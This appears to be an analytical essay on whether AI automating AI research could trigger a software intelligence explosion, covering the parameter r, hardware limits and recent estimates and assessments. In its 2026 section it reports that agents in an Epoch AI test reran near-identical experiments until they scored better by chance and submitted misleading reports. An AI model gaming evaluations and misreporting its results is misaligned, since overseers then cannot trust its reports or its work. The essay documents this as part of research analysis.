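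Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. Those three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, which makes models easier to train. The fourth, which allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

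Faster progress does not necessarily mean that research productivity rose. The pace rose from 6 to 14 points, so growth per researcher increased only if research effort after September 2024 averaged less than 2.3 times its earlier level. Developers also began using more computation to run their models at about the same time, so part of the improvement may have come from computing power instead of better ideas.

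## What the estimates imply if AI does AI research

In all the estimates so far, research effort came from people, and it grew because companies and universities hired more of them. If AI systems did the research instead, better software would add research effort, because the same computers could run more AI researchers. Whether progress then sped up or slowed down would depend on r.

### Why r = 1 is the threshold

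Epoch AI considers an extreme case in which AI systems supply all the research effort and the stock of computing power, c, stays fixed. Let A be the efficiency with which those computers run AI researchers. Research effort is then

L = cA

Putting this into the idea production function and dividing by A gives the growth rate of software efficiency:

g_A = θ c^λ A^(λ+φ−1)

Only A changes on the right-hand side. If λ is larger than 1−φ, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as software improves. If λ is smaller, growth slows down. Since r = λ/(1−φ), the dividing line is r = 1.

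Suppose φ is 0.5 and λ is 0.7, so r is 1.4. Software efficiency has just doubled in 12 months, which doubles the number of AI researchers. Because of crowding, twice as many researchers produce only 2^0.7 = 1.62 times as much progress per month, but past progress raises that by another factor of 2^0.5 = 1.41. The absolute gain per month is therefore 2.30 times what it was. The next doubling requires twice as large a gain, so it takes 2/2.30 = 0.87 times as long, or 10.4 months.

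If λ is 0.4, r is 0.8. The absolute gain per month then rises only 1.87-fold, and the next doubling takes 12.9 months.

| | r = 1.4 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 12.9 months |
| Third doubling | 9.1 months | 13.8 months |
| Eleventh doubling | 3 months | 24 months |
| Time to improve about 1,000-fold | 5.8 years | 14 years |

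With r = 1.4, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years. No real technology can improve without limit, so the equation must stop holding at some point. With r = 0.8, progress slows, but software still improves a thousandfold in 14 years.

r determines only whether progress speeds up or slows down. With λ = 0.14 and φ = 0.9, r is again 1.4, but the second doubling takes 11.7 months instead of 10.4. To predict how sharply progress would accelerate, we would need separate estimates of λ and φ, which are much less certain than the estimate of r.

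If the declines Besiroglu found are in absolute gains per researcher, they suggest that r is below 1, so progress would slow down. If they are in growth rates, they are consistent with progress either slowing down or speeding up. Even in the first case the evidence would be weak, because benchmark scores don't measure how much computing power it takes to run an AI researcher.

The assumption of fixed hardware also matters greatly. If computing power grows at a steady rate and r is below 1, the growth rate of software efficiency settles at r/(1−r) times that of computing power, or four times when r = 0.8. In this model, software progress can therefore be very rapid even if r is slightly too low for a software intelligence explosion.

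### How Epoch AI interpreted its estimates

Neither the 2024 survey by Erdil and colleagues nor Epoch AI's article about it lists Besiroglu's dissertation among earlier work. The survey shares an author and an equation with the dissertation but does not reuse its numbers.

Epoch AI concluded in 2024 that an r above 1 was very plausible for software, but that the estimates were not strong evidence for a software intelligence explosion. Some of the estimates are of training efficiency, which does not directly determine how many AI researchers a given computer can run. More efficient training lets a laboratory build a more capable model, but nobody knows how many ordinary researchers such a model could replace.

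Epoch AI's main reservation about a software intelligence explosion was that it would have to continue without faster hardware. Hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, possibly because faster computers let researchers try more complex algorithms.

### Running experiments on fixed hardware

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, considered an explosion more likely. They found that AI software has probably improved faster than the number of human researchers has grown, which implies an r above 1. Their evidence includes OpenAI's finding that the computation needed to run an image recognition model fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017. This is the kind of efficiency the argument requires. However, comparing growth rates is the naive method, which gave a figure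 for Stockfish that was almost three times too high.

Eth and Davidson accept that fixed hardware would limit how many experiments AI researchers could run at once. They reply that better algorithms have made experiments need less compute in the past, so the same computers could run more and more of them. This reply is good if small experiments are informative enough, but much weaker if researchers have to test each new idea on a model as large as the best existing ones.

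Researchers at Epoch AI roughly estimated how much this could matter. OpenAI's 2024 budget included about $1 billion for research computing and $700 million for salaries. After some adjustments, they put computing power at about two thirds of research spending. If that share reflects computing power's contribution to research, doubling the number of AI researchers on fixed hardware multiplies total research effort by only 2^(1/3), a 26% increase. The threshold for r then rises from 1 to 3, far above the median estimates for computer vision and reinforcement learning.

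Even that calculation assumes that additional researchers can always partly make up for a shortage of computers. If experiments are indispensable, the number of experiments will eventually determine the pace of progress, and no value of r would be high enough. In 2025, Whitfill and Wu tried to measure whether researchers and computing power can substitute for each other. They found that the two can, except when assuming that experiments must be run at the scale of leading models, in which case each is of little use without the other.

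*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations used in the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among the innovations that took significant resources to develop, the computation used to develop them doubled every year. This may mean that ideas increasingly need large experiments, but laboratories were also buying more computers, and researchers may have used more computation because it was available.

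Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms had contributed more than computing power to recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. But Kaplan also considered computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Both of his claims could be true if laboratories find better algorithms by running many experiments, since progress in software would then depend on hardware.

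Existing estimates of r may also be too high because algorithms such as the Transformer help more on larger computers. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this objection but expects the effect to be small, because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months. A company that compares this quarter's algorithms with last quarter's on the same computers doesn't count the advantage that older algorithms gain as computers grow. This reasoning seems right for companies' internal figures but is less helpful for the published estimates of r, many of which compare algorithms developed years apart. Davidson asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

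### Dividing research among many AI workers

Eth and Davidson expect that, soon after AI systems can do all of AI research, companies will be able to run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human ones. The available estimates of crowding come from fields that grew far more gradually. With λ = 0.5, a million times as many researchers would make progress 1,000 times faster, and the equation sets no upper limit on the speedup. But more researchers can't cut a three-month training run to two hours, and some discoveries have to come before others.

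The economist Phil Trammell has proposed an alternative equation in which the current quality of software limits how much additional research can achieve at any one time. Adding more AI researchers helps at first, then hardly at all until the software improves. This is a more severe form of the stepping-on-toes effect, because λ effectively falls towards zero as the workforce grows. Trammell's equation is more realistic than a fixed λ for very large workforces, but harder to estimate from data.

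Eth and Davidson also argue that more efficient algorithms could shorten training runs, so that each generation of AI systems takes less time to arrive than the last. For this to happen, laboratories would have to use some of their efficiency gains to finish training sooner instead of training larger models.

*Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence* (Naam, 2026) reviews what happens when many AI agents work together. Adding agents lets a system solve many problems faster, but on harder problems the gains often shrink very quickly and may stop. If AI research depends on a few difficult breakthroughs, a million copies of one model may achieve little more than a much smaller team. Naam acknowledges that the experimental data are limited. The available results also concern current models, and a better model may solve problems that no number of copies of an older one could.

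### The case for experiments

Researchers at Epoch AI have since argued that reanalysing the existing data will not settle whether r is above 1. Counts of papers miss ideas borrowed from other fields, while data on a company's staff and computers leave out academic research. Academic research effort has probably grown more slowly than research effort at AI companies, so including it would raise the estimate of r.

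They propose experiments instead. One would give research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much they discover. This would directly measure how much discovery depends on hardware, which no historical series has done. Another would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. This is harder to carry out, since few organisations can afford a training run at the scale of the leading models.

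They also suggest measuring how much software progress comes from better training data. Patel and Han (2026) did this on a small scale in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, training models on combinations of public training methods and datasets from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data reduced the computation needed 12-fold, while better models reduced it 3.7-fold. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, about ten million times fewer than 10^26, so the proportions may differ for leading models. But if data matter this much, AI systems doing research would have to keep finding or creating better data as well as better algorithms. They could filter text and write new exercises, but some past gains came from collecting more of the web, which nobody can repeat indefinitely.

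Measures of output need work too. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text after their initial training. But according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), they scored 127 and 149 on a broad capability index, and the gap was largely due to later reinforcement learning. An estimate of r based only on initial training would miss that improvement.

### AI systems doing research in 2026

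The strongest evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

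Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4-fold when other companies' models are included. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, a conclusion that bears directly on the dispute about hardware. Outsiders can't check it because, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

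A large addition of AI labour speeds up progress at first whatever the value of r, so a doubling of the pace does not show that r is above 1. In the earlier example with r = 0.8, a tenfold rise in research effort would immediately make software progress 2.5 times faster, but progress would then begin to slow down. To learn about r, we would need to know whether progress kept accelerating without additional hardware.

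Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated how much extra labour the doubling implies. Capabilities depend on training computation as well as algorithms, so algorithms must be improving about two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. If these are equally important, labour must have increased by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times.

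Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, about twelve times, but these reports are a weak check. The calculation also assumes that ideas get harder to find, so it can't be evidence that they do. Kwa (2026) made a more cautious estimate, starting from the fact that Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa concluded that coding agents had at least doubled researchers' effective output, though others at METR disagree.

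AI systems do much worse when they carry out a whole research project. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an Epoch AI test in which agents had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had not seen. Each agent had 3,000 hours on specialised chips. After an adjustment for its slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain. It apparently did so by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both agents reran nearly identical experiments until they got better scores by chance, and both submitted misleading reports. Two newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still failed to match its method.

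*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar finding from a study that gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

These findings are compatible with a large speed-up at Anthropic, because AI agents there can write code and run experiments while people choose the questions and check the answers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) describes the same division of labour at AI companies generally, with people still setting research priorities and judging which results to pursue. The equation L = cA requires research effort to grow in proportion to software efficiency, which can't happen as long as people do this work, because their checking becomes a bottleneck. The misleading reports make the bottleneck worse, since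 every result needs checking. However, Owen and Bye add that progress has been exceptionally fast and that models from a year earlier would have scored far worse.

Ege Erdil, the first author of the 2024 survey, discussed the prospects with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo in November 2026. According to Patel's summary of the conversation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil saw about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI systems more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.
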